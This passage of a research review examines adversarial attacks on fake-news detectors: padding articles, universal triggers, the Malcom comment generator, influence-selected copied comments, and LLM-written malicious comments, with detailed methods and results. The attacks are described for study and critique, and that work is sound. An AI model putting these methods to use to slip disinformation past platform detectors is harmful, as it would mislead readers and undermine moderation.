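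Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, ran a much larger test. They collected over 158,000 articles that 48 news sources published during 40 weeks of 2018, and labelled each article mainstream, unreliable or biased according to its source. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 197 features of an article, mostly measures of style such as punctuation, sentence length and emotional wording. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random unreliable article as more suspicious than a random mainstream one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Trained on two weeks of data, the classifier had an AUC of 0.94, which gradually fell to 0.87 over the following 38 weeks without any attack.

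In the attack, some unreliable publishers began on 1 April to mix sentences from mainstream articles of the same week into their own articles. The added text ranged from 10% to 150% of the original article's length. Small amounts represent visible copying, which distracts readers from the publisher's message. The largest amount represents text hidden from readers but still picked up by automatic collectors.

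A classifier that the researchers never retrained got worse as the amount of copied text and the number of publishers grew. One that they retrained every week on the latest eight weeks of articles got worse at first but fully recovered within weeks, even with heavy padding. Horne and colleagues conclude that signs of unreliable writing, such as emotional language, which padding can dilute but not remove, affect the classifier's verdict more than the absence of mainstream style does.

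The recovery probably overstates how well retraining would protect other detectors. Of the 197 features, 97 describe the headline and one records whether the source has a Wikipedia page, and padding the body changes none of these. The attack also stayed the same for months, which gave the classifier time to learn it. A publisher who wanted to get just one story past the classifier could succeed before the next retraining. Retraining also depends on fresh examples. When unreliable sources blocked the researchers from collecting their articles, performance fell sharply once the eight-week memory had run out.

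### Triggers against a fact-checking model

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) applied universal triggers to a task closer to credibility classification. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on FEVER, a dataset of short claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, to label each claim as supported, refuted, or impossible to judge from the evidence. The attack put one word in front of the claim, and they averaged the results over the ten best triggers for each change of label.

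Many of the best triggers were negations, which often make a supported claim false. The model's new verdict is then correct, so the attack fails the validity condition that Jia and Liang set. The researchers therefore ran the search again with a second objective that favoured words which, according to a separate language model, kept the claim's meaning close to the original. The number of negations among the 18 leading triggers fell from 8 to 1. The table gives the model's F1 score, which in classification combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

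| Change the attacker wants | No trigger | Any trigger | Meaning-preserving trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claim labelled refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Refuted claim labelled supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| All six changes of label | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |

For supported claims, the drop in the second search was only about a quarter as large as in the first. Restricting the choice of words explains part of the difference, but much of the first drop evidently came from changes in meaning rather than mistakes by the model. Any trigger study that does not check for changes in meaning could have the same problem.

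It was hard to make a refuted claim look supported, the counterpart of promotion, with either kind of trigger. Wallace and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their sentence-pair models, and their explanation fits here too. A claim looks supported when it matches its evidence, and one fixed word cannot match the evidence for thousands of different claims. A classifier that judges an article by style alone does not compare it with evidence, so it may lack this protection.

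Atanasova and colleagues also had the language model GPT-2 write new claims that contained trigger words. The fact-checker's F1 score was 0.635 on the claims written with meaning-preserving triggers. The claims read well, but they replace the original text instead of adding to it.

### Why fixed phrases are easy to spot

The simplest weakness of a universal trigger is that when the same odd phrase appears under hundreds of stories, a platform can search for it and remove every copy. Many triggers are also ungrammatical, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes the older ones as easy to detect with simple heuristics.

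Both weaknesses are only partial. In the review experiments of Wallace and colleagues, searches from different starting points reached similar losses, which means many effective triggers exist and an attacker could rotate them. A single word may also be too short to stand out. Atanasova and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict. Adding a trigger raised the average only from 11.9 to 13.0, a small change compared with the variation between claims. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes phrases that succeeded and still looked natural to people. However, a natural phrase is still reused across articles and is unrelated to the story it accompanies. Le and colleagues used universal triggers as a baseline for a generator that writes a different comment for each article.

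Recent attacks that target the article text to fool credibility classifiers have tended to rewrite it. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) used a language model to rephrase text, broke the rephrasings into small changes, and applied these until the verdict changed, under realistic limits on the number of queries. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) concerns articles whose emotional tone a language model has altered. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tests detectors on fake news that people produced with AI under different strategies. These experiments change or replace the original text, so they do not show whether adding a fixed phrase would still work on a current classifier.

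### Why BODEGA does not measure this attack

BODEGA, the benchmark that Przybyła and colleagues built for credibility classifiers, rewards an attacker for changing the verdict while changing the text as little as possible. Each attacked text receives

score = verdict changed (1 or 0) × semantic similarity × character similarity.

The eight attack programs in the benchmark replace characters or words, insert individual words, or paraphrase. None appends a sentence, and the benchmark excludes gradient-based methods such as the trigger search.

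The formula also works better for edits than for additions. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character changes to the length of the longer text, so adding m characters to a text of n characters gives a score of n / (n + m). Although the original text stays intact in every case, adding a 100-character sentence gives a score of 0.97 for a 3,000-character article but 0.5 for a 100-character claim, and padding an article by 150% gives 0.4.

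The mismatch matters most for rumours, where BODEGA lets the attacker reword any part of a thread, including other people's replies. The best attack on rumour detection reversed 62% of the verdicts, but its average score was only 0.25, which made this look like the safest of the four tasks. The score was low mainly because the semantic similarity was 0.42, and the researchers advise caution about that measure on Twitter threads.

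BODEGA gives a reason not to assume that newer classifiers are safer. On fact-checking, the best attack for passing off refuted claims as supported scored 27% higher against Gemma, a language model with 7 billion parameters, than against the much smaller BERT. Finding out whether the same holds for added text would require a different test, with limits on what the attacker may add and people judging whether the addition should change the verdict.

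## Experiments with a comment generator trained against a classifier

Malcom, the text generator that Le and colleagues built for their attack, learns in training what kind of comment changes a detector's verdict. It can then write a different comment for each new article without consulting any detector. Universal triggers, by contrast, put the same phrase under every story, and the attack of Wang and colleagues has to search for a new sentence for each text. Le and colleagues presented Malcom in 2020 as the first attack on fake news detectors through comments. They added the comments to the detectors' input and recorded the verdicts, without posting anything on a live platform.

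### How the generator learns to write comments

Malcom writes one word at a time. The probability that it writes a comment c of T words under an article x is

p(c | x, z) = p(c₁ | x, z) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, z) × … × p(c_T | c₁, …, c_{T−1}, x, z).

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the article, the comment's earlier words and z, a vector of random numbers. A new z can produce a different comment on the same article.

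The generator first trains on real articles and the comments under them, learning to predict each word of a comment from the words before it. After this stage it can write plausible comments, but they aren't yet aimed at changing the classifier's verdict. A style module then trains it to write comments that look human and suit the article, while an attack module trains it to write comments that change the verdict.

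For realism, the style module trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish generated comments from real ones. Dongwon Lee, one of the researchers, explained in Defense One's *Meet the AI That’s Defeating Automated Fact Checkers* (2020) that the two networks compete until the generated comments are hard to tell from human ones. If the discriminator gives a real comment c the score D(c) and a generated comment c* the score D(c*), then

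- the discriminator minimises −log σ(D(c*) − D(c)), and
- the generator minimises −log σ(D(c) − D(c*)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. D therefore works as a suspicion score, which the discriminator tries to raise for generated comments and the generator tries to lower. If a real comment scores −1 and a generated one 2, the generator's loss is 3.05. When both score −1, the loss is 0.69. The generated comment doesn't have to be good in any absolute sense, only no more suspicious than real comments, which are often badly written.

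For relevance, the style module compares the comments with article titles. Titles are short, they summarise the article, and earlier research suggested that people often comment after reading little else. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = √[ average k(t, t′) + average k(c, c′) − 2 × average k(t, c) ],

where t and t′ are titles, c and c′ are generated comments, and k is close to 1 for similar texts and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose that titles resemble one another with an average k of 0.6, that comments do too, and that titles and comments resemble each other only at 0.2. The discrepancy is then √0.8, or 0.89. If the similarity between titles and comments rises to 0.5, the discrepancy falls to 0.45.

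This measure normally compares two whole collections, so comments could resemble the titles overall without fitting their own articles. The last term of Le and colleagues' published formula pairs each title with the comment written for the same article, which rewards a closer match between the two. Malcom also generates several comments for each article, using different values of z, and keeps the one whose topic best matches the title.

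### How the detector's gradient reaches the generator

The attack module connects the generator to a trained detector f, which takes an article and its comments and returns the probability that the article is fake. The attacker sets a target label L*, with 0 for real and 1 for fake. For N articles, the generator minimises

L_attack = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ L* log f(xᵢ, Cᵢ*) + (1 − L*) log(1 − f(xᵢ, Cᵢ*)) ],

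where Cᵢ* is the list of comments under article xᵢ with the planted comment added. In words, the loss is large when the detector gives the target label a low probability and small when it gives that label a high one.

For promotion, L* is 0, so only the second term remains. If the detector gives a fake article a 90% probability of being fake with the comment added, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. A comment that lowers this probability to 20% has a loss of 0.22. This is the same loss used to train an ordinary classifier, except that the attacker's target replaces the correct label and training updates the generator instead of the detector.

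The gradient combines how the detector's output depends on the comment's words with how those words depend on the generator's parameters. The generator has to choose actual words, which breaks the link between the two. If a small parameter change raises a word's probability from 30% to 31%, the generator usually chooses the same words and the verdict doesn't change. Occasionally the choice switches abruptly to another word. Neither case gives a gradient that could guide the training.

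Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, describe the solution that Malcom uses. A program can draw a word at random by adding noise gᵢ of a particular kind (from the Gumbel distribution) to the logarithm of each word's probability πᵢ and taking the word with the highest total. The Gumbel-Softmax method keeps the noise but replaces the choice of a single word with a weighting over all of them:

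yᵢ = exp[(log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ].

The temperature τ controls how close the weighting is to choosing a single word. If three words have totals of 1, 0.5 and −1, their weights are 57%, 35% and 8% at τ = 1, but 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero at τ = 0.1. During training, the detector receives this weighted blend of words. Because the weights change smoothly, a gradient can pass through them to the generator.

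A posted comment has to consist of whole words, so a blend of words only approximates one. A low temperature makes the approximation more accurate but also makes the gradients vary widely from one sample to the next. Jang and colleagues usually start at a high temperature and gradually lower it.

An older alternative treats the detector's output as a reward and needs no gradient from the detector. It would suit an attacker who can only send queries, but its estimates are much noisier, and Jang and colleagues point out that the variance grows with the number of dimensions. Malcom's method needs a detector whose parameters the attacker knows, so a black-box attacker has to use a surrogate.

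The four losses (predicting real comments, realism, relevance and attack) have equal weight in the final sum. None of them requires a comment to be true, or even to express an opinion about the story.

### The detectors and the rival attacks

Le and colleagues trained Malcom and the detectors separately on GossipCop and PHEME, using nine tenths of each dataset. They tested them on the remaining articles, about 480 from GossipCop and 550 from PHEME. After cleaning, GossipCop had about 24 comments per article and PHEME had about ten.

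The surrogate was a detector that processes comments in order with a recurrent network. It was 70% accurate on GossipCop and 71% accurate on PHEME. The black-box targets were TextCNN, dEFEND, the reduced version of CSI, another recurrent detector of the same design as the surrogate, and a detector that averages comment vectors from a convolutional network. All the detectors had accuracies between 61% and 78%. In the main experiment, the planted comment was the only comment on each article.

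CopyCat, the simplest rival attack, randomly picks a comment from a related training article that has the label the attacker wants. The other rivals modify that comment. HotFlip, the gradient method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, replaces the comment's most influential word. TextBugger misspells or replaces a word. The universal trigger attack puts a fixed phrase in front of the comment, but the researchers required the phrase to be drawn from 30 words typical of the article's topic. This keeps the phrase relevant but probably makes it weaker than one drawn from the whole vocabulary.

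In one example, the article was about why Hollywood had stopped casting the actress Renée Zellweger. CopyCat's comment was about a woman who got her smile from her father. Malcom generated a question about why anyone needed to ruin "this season". The question suits celebrity news in general but has little to do with the article, so these experiments use a loose standard of relevance.

### White-box and black-box results

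The table gives the attack success rates for promotion. The white-box columns give results for the recurrent surrogate, and the black-box columns give averages over the five other detectors.

| Attack | GossipCop, white-box | GossipCop, black-box | PHEME, white-box | PHEME, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row marked "baseline" | 41.6% | 54.5% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| CopyCat | 49.7% | 72.5% | 78.4% | 74.6% |
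| HotFlip | 80.3% | 82.0% | 95.8% | 81.9% |
| TextBugger | 74.9% | 76.7% | 97.5% | 81.7% |
| Universal trigger | 92.9% | 77.0% | 95.1% | 77.2% |
| Malcom | 98.1% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 86.5% |

With white-box access, Malcom is clearly the best attack on GossipCop. On PHEME, TextBugger is slightly ahead of it, and four attacks are within three points of one another. A few test articles could account for differences this small.

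The black-box columns separate the attacks better. Adding a universal trigger to CopyCat's comment raises the success rate on GossipCop by 43 points against the surrogate but by less than five against the other detectors, so most of the trigger's effect is specific to the surrogate. Malcom's advantage over CopyCat on GossipCop also shrinks, from 48 points to 20, but is still substantial. One likely reason Malcom's advantage carries over better is that it learns from thousands of articles and has to produce comments that work on many of them, whereas HotFlip and TextBugger look for the best change to one comment under one article.

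The success rates also differ by detector.

| Black-box target | GossipCop: baseline | GossipCop: CopyCat | GossipCop: Malcom | PHEME: baseline | PHEME: CopyCat | PHEME: Malcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 50.9% | 68.9% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 78.3% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional | 49.9% | 68.8% | 94.1% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| CSI, reduced | 51.6% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 60.6% | 82.1% | 88.8% |
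| TextCNN | 54.8% | 77.4% | 87.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| dEFEND | 65.2% | 80.2% | 91.2% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 76.0% |

Malcom succeeds most often against the recurrent detector, which shares the surrogate's design. dEFEND is the most resistant detector on PHEME, but on GossipCop it has the highest baseline of the five detectors and also the highest rate for CopyCat, so its co-attention evidently gives no consistent protection. Co-attention may even make comments copied from similar articles more effective, since such comments probably share terms with the text, but the study doesn't isolate this effect.

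CopyCat's results suggest caution about small differences in success rate. CopyCat never uses the detector, so it should succeed about equally often against two detectors with the same design and training data. On PHEME it does, at 78.4% and 78.3%. On GossipCop, it succeeds 49.7% of the time against the surrogate and 68.9% against the other recurrent detector. This 19-point gap between similar detectors is about as large as Malcom's average black-box advantage over CopyCat on that dataset. Malcom beats CopyCat on all five targets in both datasets, so its advantage is unlikely to be chance, but the exact size is uncertain.

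The quality of CopyCat's comments also explains part of the other attacks' success. Those attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average when they modified a CopyCat comment, 78% when they started from a comment already under the article, and 75% when they started from the article's title. An attacker needs no technical skill to copy a comment from elsewhere, and starting from a copied comment raised the average success rate on these detectors by more than ten percentage points.

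### Turning real news into fake

For demotion, the attacker only has to set L* to 1 and train again. With white-box access, Malcom succeeded about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME. Promotion was only slightly easier, at 98% and 97%. The comment under the *Guardian* article came from the demotion experiment.

Le and colleagues' experiments do not show the asymmetry that protected refuted claims in Atanasova and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, as one would expect with a detector that does not check claims against evidence. Le and colleagues report no baseline for demotion and no separate results for each black-box target, so it is unclear how much of the 92% and 95% an ordinary comment would have achieved, and whether demotion transfers as well as promotion.

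### When genuine comments are already there

On GossipCop, the researchers also tested articles with up to 20 genuine comments and varied the attack ratio (the number of planted comments divided by the number of existing ones). At a ratio of 40%, Malcom's success rate against the surrogate was at least 80% however many genuine comments there were. The universal trigger, the next best attack, needed a ratio of 100% to do as well.

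At a ratio of 40%, an attacker plants two comments for every five genuine ones, so planted comments make up about 29% of the whole thread. This is little work for a new story, but for one with thousands of comments it would be a conspicuous campaign, unless the detector uses only the first few comments.

In the black-box tests, Malcom became more effective as the number of existing comments grew, provided the ratio was at least 40%. At a fixed ratio, more existing comments also meant more planted ones, and planting several different comments gives the attacker more chances to fool an unknown detector. The rival attacks gained little from extra comments, perhaps because all their comments relied on the same weakness of the surrogate.

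### What each module contributes

Le and colleagues also trained versions of Malcom with one or both modules removed. With neither module, the generator had a success rate against the surrogate of 39.2% on GossipCop and 51.9% on PHEME. With only the style module, the rate was 43.4% on GossipCop. With only the attack module, it was 98.6% on GossipCop and 100% on PHEME, slightly higher than for the full system.

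The attack module therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase, and the style module makes the attack slightly less effective. The reduction is larger in black-box attacks on PHEME, where the average success rate is 92.6% without the style module and 86.5% with it. The difference is more than ten points against dEFEND.

An attacker might still want the style module, because a generator trained only to attack soon repeats a few words. On PHEME, removing the module cut the quality score, which measures overlap with the wording of real comments, from 0.776 to 0.517. On GossipCop, the score fell only from 0.759 to 0.740. The score is also a poor measure of realism. Comments by real people scored lower than Malcom's on both datasets, because real people use a wider vocabulary and repeat one another's phrases less. The style module matters most if a platform screens comments before they reach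 the detector. The researchers tested this situation with filters, a classifier for machine-written comments and human judges.

The evidence that the style module improves relevance is less clear. Adding the module to the attacking generator raises the relevance score on GossipCop from 0.659 to 0.730. But the researchers define the score as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the topics of the article and the comment, so a higher score means the topics differ more. They treat a high score as good throughout, so the formula is probably a misprint. If it is correct, the module made the comments less relevant.

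One result from the PHEME tests also needs care. For the version with only the style module, Le and colleagues list a relevance of 1.431 and a success rate of 85.0%. Every other relevance score is below 1, and the listed diversity is also far from the other diversity scores. The values are almost certainly shifted by one column, which would make 0.850 the relevance score and leave the success rate missing. If the printed success rate were correct, a generator with no attack training would change 85% of verdicts.

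### How much of the headline figure is due to the attack

Defense One reported that Malcom beat five leading detectors about 93.5% of the time, and black-box detectors 90% of the time. Both figures follow the paper's abstract. The detailed results support the 90%, with an average of 89% over the ten black-box promotion tests. The 93.5% matches the average of the two white-box demotion rates, 92% and 95%, but the paper describes only one white-box target, a recurrent detector, and gives no white-box results for five different detectors.

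The largest deduction comes from the baseline. Le and colleagues never explain what this row measures, but in tests on the surrogate it is close to the plain generator's success rate (41.6% compared with 39.2% on GossipCop, and 53.3% compared with 51.9% on PHEME). It probably shows what happens when the detector receives an ordinary comment or no comment. If so, the attack itself still has a large effect, adding about 57 percentage points on GossipCop and 43 on PHEME in the white-box tests, and an average of about 38 and 32 in the black-box tests.

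The high baseline may also be due to the success measure, judging by its wording. Le and colleagues describe an attack that aims for "real" as making the detector label a given share of *all* the articles it would otherwise have classified correctly as "real". If this includes real articles, they count as successes even when the comment changes nothing. About 60% of GossipCop and 64% of PHEME is real news, so a comment with no effect could score roughly that much. Malcom's 76.0% against dEFEND on PHEME would then mean that only about a third of the fake stories passed as real, if the detector is equally accurate on both classes and all the real stories kept their label.

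This broader reading does not fit every result. The white-box baseline on GossipCop is only 41.6%, well below the share of real articles, so the usual definition may still be correct. A separate count for fake stories would show which definition applies.

The detectors' low accuracy is a further reason for doubt. They were right only 61% to 78% of the time, and many of their correct verdicts may have been close to the threshold, where a small change in the score would reverse them. Detectors can now do much better on some data. Tong and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.94 for their own detector on Weibo16, even with malicious comments in the input. That dataset is in Chinese and uses different labels, so the scores are not directly comparable.

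The low accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers trained the detectors. In a training log that Le and colleagues published with their code, a recurrent detector reaches 89% accuracy on rumour data, compared with 71% in their paper. The code page does not explain the difference. It also includes an example from early in Malcom's training, in which a comment made up almost entirely of one repeated word changed the verdict from real to fake on a story about a police incident at the Canadian parliament. One case is not enough to estimate a success rate, but this one is clearly an error in processing language, since no reader could take the comment as evidence.

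### What transfer shows about a real black-box attack

The black-box tests show that the attack works on more than one set of parameters and more than one architecture. Comments generated to fool a recurrent network also misled detectors that average comments, apply filters to them, or weight them by attention, so a platform can't rely on keeping its architecture secret for protection.

However, the targets had much in common with the surrogate. They were all trained on the same articles and comments, those that took the article as input encoded it in the same way, and one had the same design as the surrogate. Malcom was also trained to write comments on that data. The researchers leave open whether comments built on political fake news, for example, would work against a detector for health news.

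Research on image classifiers suggests that overlap between the attacker's data and the target's affects how well an attack works. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows and can do. Among the attacks without queries, they found none that assumed plenty of data from a different source than the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. They also cite evidence that success can drop sharply when the two sets of data no longer closely overlap. The size of that drop can't be assumed to hold for comments, but Malcom's results come from complete overlap, which favours the attacker.

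Whether the attack works on other data therefore depends on why it transfers. If Malcom exploits accidental associations in GossipCop, like the chance word weights that Kuleshov and colleagues describe, a detector trained on other articles will learn different associations and the attack should mostly fail. If it exploits lasting differences between the comments people write under real and fake stories, it should work on other data too. Training the surrogate on one half of a dataset and the target on the other half would help distinguish these explanations.

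Malcom received no feedback from its black-box targets, but a real attacker might. If a platform displays a warning on stories that its detector labels fake, an attacker can post a comment and see whether the warning appears or disappears. Suya and colleagues describe attacks that use a target's responses to make a surrogate more like it. This feedback would be slow, and the warning could also change because of other changes to the thread or a moderator's decision, but the feedback could make up for some of the missing training data.

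## Experiments with reused human comments and comments written by language models

Malcom requires an attacker to train a text generator against a detector. CopyCat needs no training, but it copies a comment at random from a related article. Koren and colleagues tested whether copied comments work better if the attacker first measures how strongly each one affects a detector.

### Choosing a real comment by its influence

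Koren and colleagues prefer real comments because, they say, machine-written ones can be recognised with 99% accuracy. That figure may be too high for newer language models, since the only comment generator they discuss is Malcom. A copied comment avoids being recognised as machine-written because a person wrote it.

They call a comment's effect on the detector its influence. For a comment c posted under an article a,

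influence(c) = P(fake | a and c) − P(fake | a).

Here P(fake | a) is the detector's confidence that the article is fake when it has no comments, and P(fake | a and c) is its confidence when c is the only comment. If a comment lowers this confidence from 70% to 55%, its influence is −0.15.

To promote a fake story, the attacker collects comments from real articles and keeps those with negative influence. A stricter version keeps only comments whose influence exceeds a threshold θ in magnitude. From these, the attacker selects h comments, either topic-specific or generic, and adds a single comment to the story. Topic-specific comments resemble the target article in theme. Generic comments have little in common even with the article they came from, so they would fit almost any article. To demote a real story, the attacker takes comments with positive influence from fake articles.

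An earlier abstract, *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, describes how to find the two kinds by grouping articles and comments into topics and computing the distances between them. In preliminary tests on dEFEND, comments chosen this way beat CopyCat in most cases.

A weakness of the influence score is that the attacker measures it under one article and uses the comment under another. Suppose a detector adds up evidence and a certain comment always lowers the log-odds of "fake" by 1.8. Under an article that the detector scores as 90% likely to be fake, the comment lowers the probability to 60%, an influence of −0.30. Under an article scored at 99%, it lowers the probability only to 94%, an influence of −0.05, and a strict threshold would reject the comment. Yet the same comment would reverse the verdict on a target scored at 80% by lowering the probability to 40%. Measuring influence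 in log-odds would solve this problem for a detector that adds up evidence, but would not be enough for one that uses attention, where a comment's weight also depends on the article and the other comments.

Scoring comments also takes many queries, roughly 120,000 for all the comments in GossipCop. The attacker would need to do this only once, but most platforms would notice. Koren and colleagues therefore also computed the comments' influence on surrogate models (RoBERTa, TextCNN and a recurrent network), then tested the chosen comments on the target classifiers.

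### Which detectors resisted copied comments

On GossipCop and PolitiFact, the chosen comments matched or beat both CopyCat and Malcom in nearly every case, with or without a surrogate. Koren and colleagues reported these rankings in a 2024 extended abstract without success rates, so it does not show how large the advantage was. They published a full article in the *International Journal of Data Science and Analytics* in 2025.

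Part of the advantage over CopyCat may come from the number of attempts. CopyCat draws one comment, whereas Koren and colleagues selected h comments, partly to increase the chance of success. The abstract does not describe how they went from h comments to the single one they added. If the attacker may try all h and count a success when any of them works, the success rate can be high even if each comment often fails. With five comments that each have an independent 40% chance of reversing a verdict, at least one works 92% of the time.

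TextCNN, which was right on 69% of articles, was the easiest detector to fool. RoBERTa and dEFEND were both more than 80% accurate, but dEFEND resisted the attacks better. Koren and colleagues attribute this to dEFEND being built to detect fake news, while RoBERTa is a general-purpose model, but one pair of detectors can't establish that. In Le and colleagues' GossipCop tests, CopyCat succeeded slightly more often against dEFEND than against TextCNN. Their dEFEND was less accurate than Koren and colleagues' version, whose scores may have been further from the threshold on most articles because it was better trained.

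Topic-specific comments were particularly effective for promotion. This would fit dEFEND's co-attention, though the abstract does not break the result down by detector.

All the attacks worked best on articles with no comments. Koren and colleagues expected this because the detectors are less accurate without comments. The detectors are probably also less certain of their correct verdicts on these articles, and there are no genuine comments to dilute the effect of a planted one.

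### Writing a comment around influential words

A copied comment never fits its new article perfectly. Ahmed and Spezzano instead had a language model write a new comment, and they used SHAP (short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations") to decide which words the comment should contain. SHAP is a method for explaining classifiers that gives each word in a text a score for its contribution to the verdict. Developers normally use it to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence.

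SHAP adapts a formula that economists devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The score of word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and f is the classifier's output when it receives only the words in brackets. The last factor is the change that word i makes when it joins the set. The fraction turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which someone could add the words one by one.

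In an invented example, a text has two words, A and B. The classifier gives a 40% probability of "fake" with neither word, 60% with A alone, 50% with B alone and 90% with both. Adding A raises the probability by 20 points if it comes first and by 40 if it comes after B, so A's score is the average, 30 points. B's score is the average of 10 and 30, or 20 points. The two scores add up to 50 points, the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so programs estimate the scores from a sample of them.

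In a naive Bayes classifier that gives its output in log-odds, a word changes the output by the same amount whichever other words are present, and SHAP recovers that fixed weight. Ahmed and Spezzano's attack can therefore be seen as the spammers' good-word attack adapted to neural networks. But in a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so a word that pushed the verdict towards "real" in one text may have no effect in a new comment.

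Ahmed and Spezzano gave the influential words to a language model, asked it for a believable comment that used them, and appended the result to the article. They compared this attack with Malcom, CopyCat and retrieving existing comments. In their abstract, they call the method "competitive" with the other methods but also say it has higher success rates, so the size of any advantage is uncertain.

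### Success in one direction only

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, gives success rates for each detector in the study. It is not a reliable source, because it lists the same TextCNN rate as 0% at the top of the page and 100% in its table. The figures below are therefore provisional, but the pattern is striking enough to examine.

| Detector | Promotion (fake to real) | Demotion (real to fake) |
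|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 100% | 1.40% |
| dEFEND | 3.56% | 18.83% |
| RoBERTa | 3.47% | 20.59% |

If these rates are right, TextCNN's result probably reflects TextCNN itself more than the comments. A detector that labels a document "real" whenever a comment is added, whatever the comment contains, has a promotion rate of 100% and a demotion rate of 0%. TextCNN's rates are within two percentage points of these.

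Such a bias would fit the low accuracy that Koren and colleagues measured. About 60% of GossipCop's articles are real and 40% are fake, so a detector that correctly labels 95% of the real ones but only 30% of the fake ones has an accuracy of 69%, the same as their TextCNN. In a test set of 480 articles, it would detect only 58 of the 192 fake ones, probably by narrow margins. A promotion rate of 100% would then mean that the attack reversed those 58 verdicts.

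As a control, the researchers could test whether the comments' wording mattered by adding comments written for demotion, or harmless ones, to the fake articles that TextCNN had caught. If those articles also passed as real, the wording would have played no part in the attack's success.

dEFEND and RoBERTa show a milder bias in the opposite direction, with demotion five or six times as successful as promotion. A promotion rate below 4% is also very far from the 91.2% that Malcom achieved against Le and colleagues' dEFEND on GossipCop. If the new attack really is competitive with Malcom, Malcom must also have done far worse in this setup than in its original one. The detector's training, the presence of other comments and the way of counting successes could all contribute to a gap of that size, and any of them may matter more than who or what wrote the comment.

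OwnYourAI reports that a BERT classifier was the surrogate and that two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model wrote the comments. RoBERTa was as resistant to promotion as dEFEND, even though its close relation to BERT might suggest that the attack would transfer well. The language models only partly followed their instructions. Depending on the direction of the attack, they used about 30% to 41% of the words they were supposed to include and about 6% to 16% of those they were supposed to avoid.

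### Comments written without any detector

Ahmed and Spezzano's attacker still needs a classifier to find the influential words. The attacks that Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested in *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments* did not need one. They introduced CogniDir, a detector trained on malicious comments to resist them, but first measured how much such comments harm detectors without that training.

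Language models wrote three types of comment. The example for all three is a true report in which a local health bureau announces no new cases of a respiratory illness and advises people to keep wearing masks in crowds.

- Fact distortion invents details. The comment claims that a hospital had reported 47 new cases.
- Logical confusion argues badly from what the article contains. The comment reasons that if there were no cases, nobody would need masks, so either the treatment has failed or the data are false.
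- Emotional manipulation works on fear or anger. The comment cites a friend at the hospital who says that officials are hiding deaths.

The language model first picked out the article's main points and a misleading direction, then wrote a comment of the requested type in the tone of an ordinary user. Three models of different sizes (Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-32B) each wrote some of the comments, so that they would not all have the same style. Tong and colleagues finalized the instructions before generating the comments in bulk and did not adjust the instructions based on how well the comments fooled detectors. The attacker therefore needs only the article and a freely available language model, with no gradients, queries, surrogate model or training data.

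### How far the scores fell

The table gives each detector's macro-F1 score before and after the attack. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for real and fake news. The last two rows, calculated from the numbers of real and fake items in the test sets, show the score of a detector that always gives the same answer.

| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 → 0.727 | 0.884 → 0.557 | 0.648 → 0.407 |
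| Dual-CAN | 0.895 → 0.366 | 0.872 → 0.436 | 0.628 → 0.377 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 → 0.578 | 0.892 → 0.640 | 0.662 → 0.456 |
| L-Defense | 0.882 → 0.706 | 0.860 → 0.666 | 0.610 → 0.343 |
| ARG | 0.884 → 0.619 | 0.812 → 0.576 | 0.712 → 0.440 |
| CogniDir, before its special training | 0.955 → 0.792 | 0.936 → 0.728 | 0.822 → 0.552 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.322 → 0.291 | 0.345 → 0.292 | 0.294 → 0.238 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.686 → 0.334 | 0.654 → 0.315 | 0.468 → 0.184 |
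| Llama-3-8B | 0.598 → 0.324 | 0.582 → 0.363 | 0.377 → 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 → 0.282 | 0.823 → 0.367 | 0.553 → 0.343 |
| Always "real" | 0.381 | 0.374 | 0.415 |
| Always "fake" | 0.278 | 0.287 | 0.225 |

Every detector lost accuracy on every dataset. Several had scored above 0.88 on Weibo16 before the attack, so its success does not depend on weak detectors, whereas Malcom's might have. Dual-CAN, which uses co-attention like dEFEND, fell from 0.895 to slightly below the score it would get by always answering "real".

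The ranking of the detectors depends on the dataset. Of the five detectors from earlier research, dEFEND lost the least on Weibo16, though L-Defense lost almost as little. On Weibo20, dEFEND lost more than any of the others except Dual-CAN. This is another reason to doubt that dEFEND's design protects it in general.

Tong and colleagues broke the results down by direction for GenFEND, a detector that supplements readers' comments with comments from a language model.

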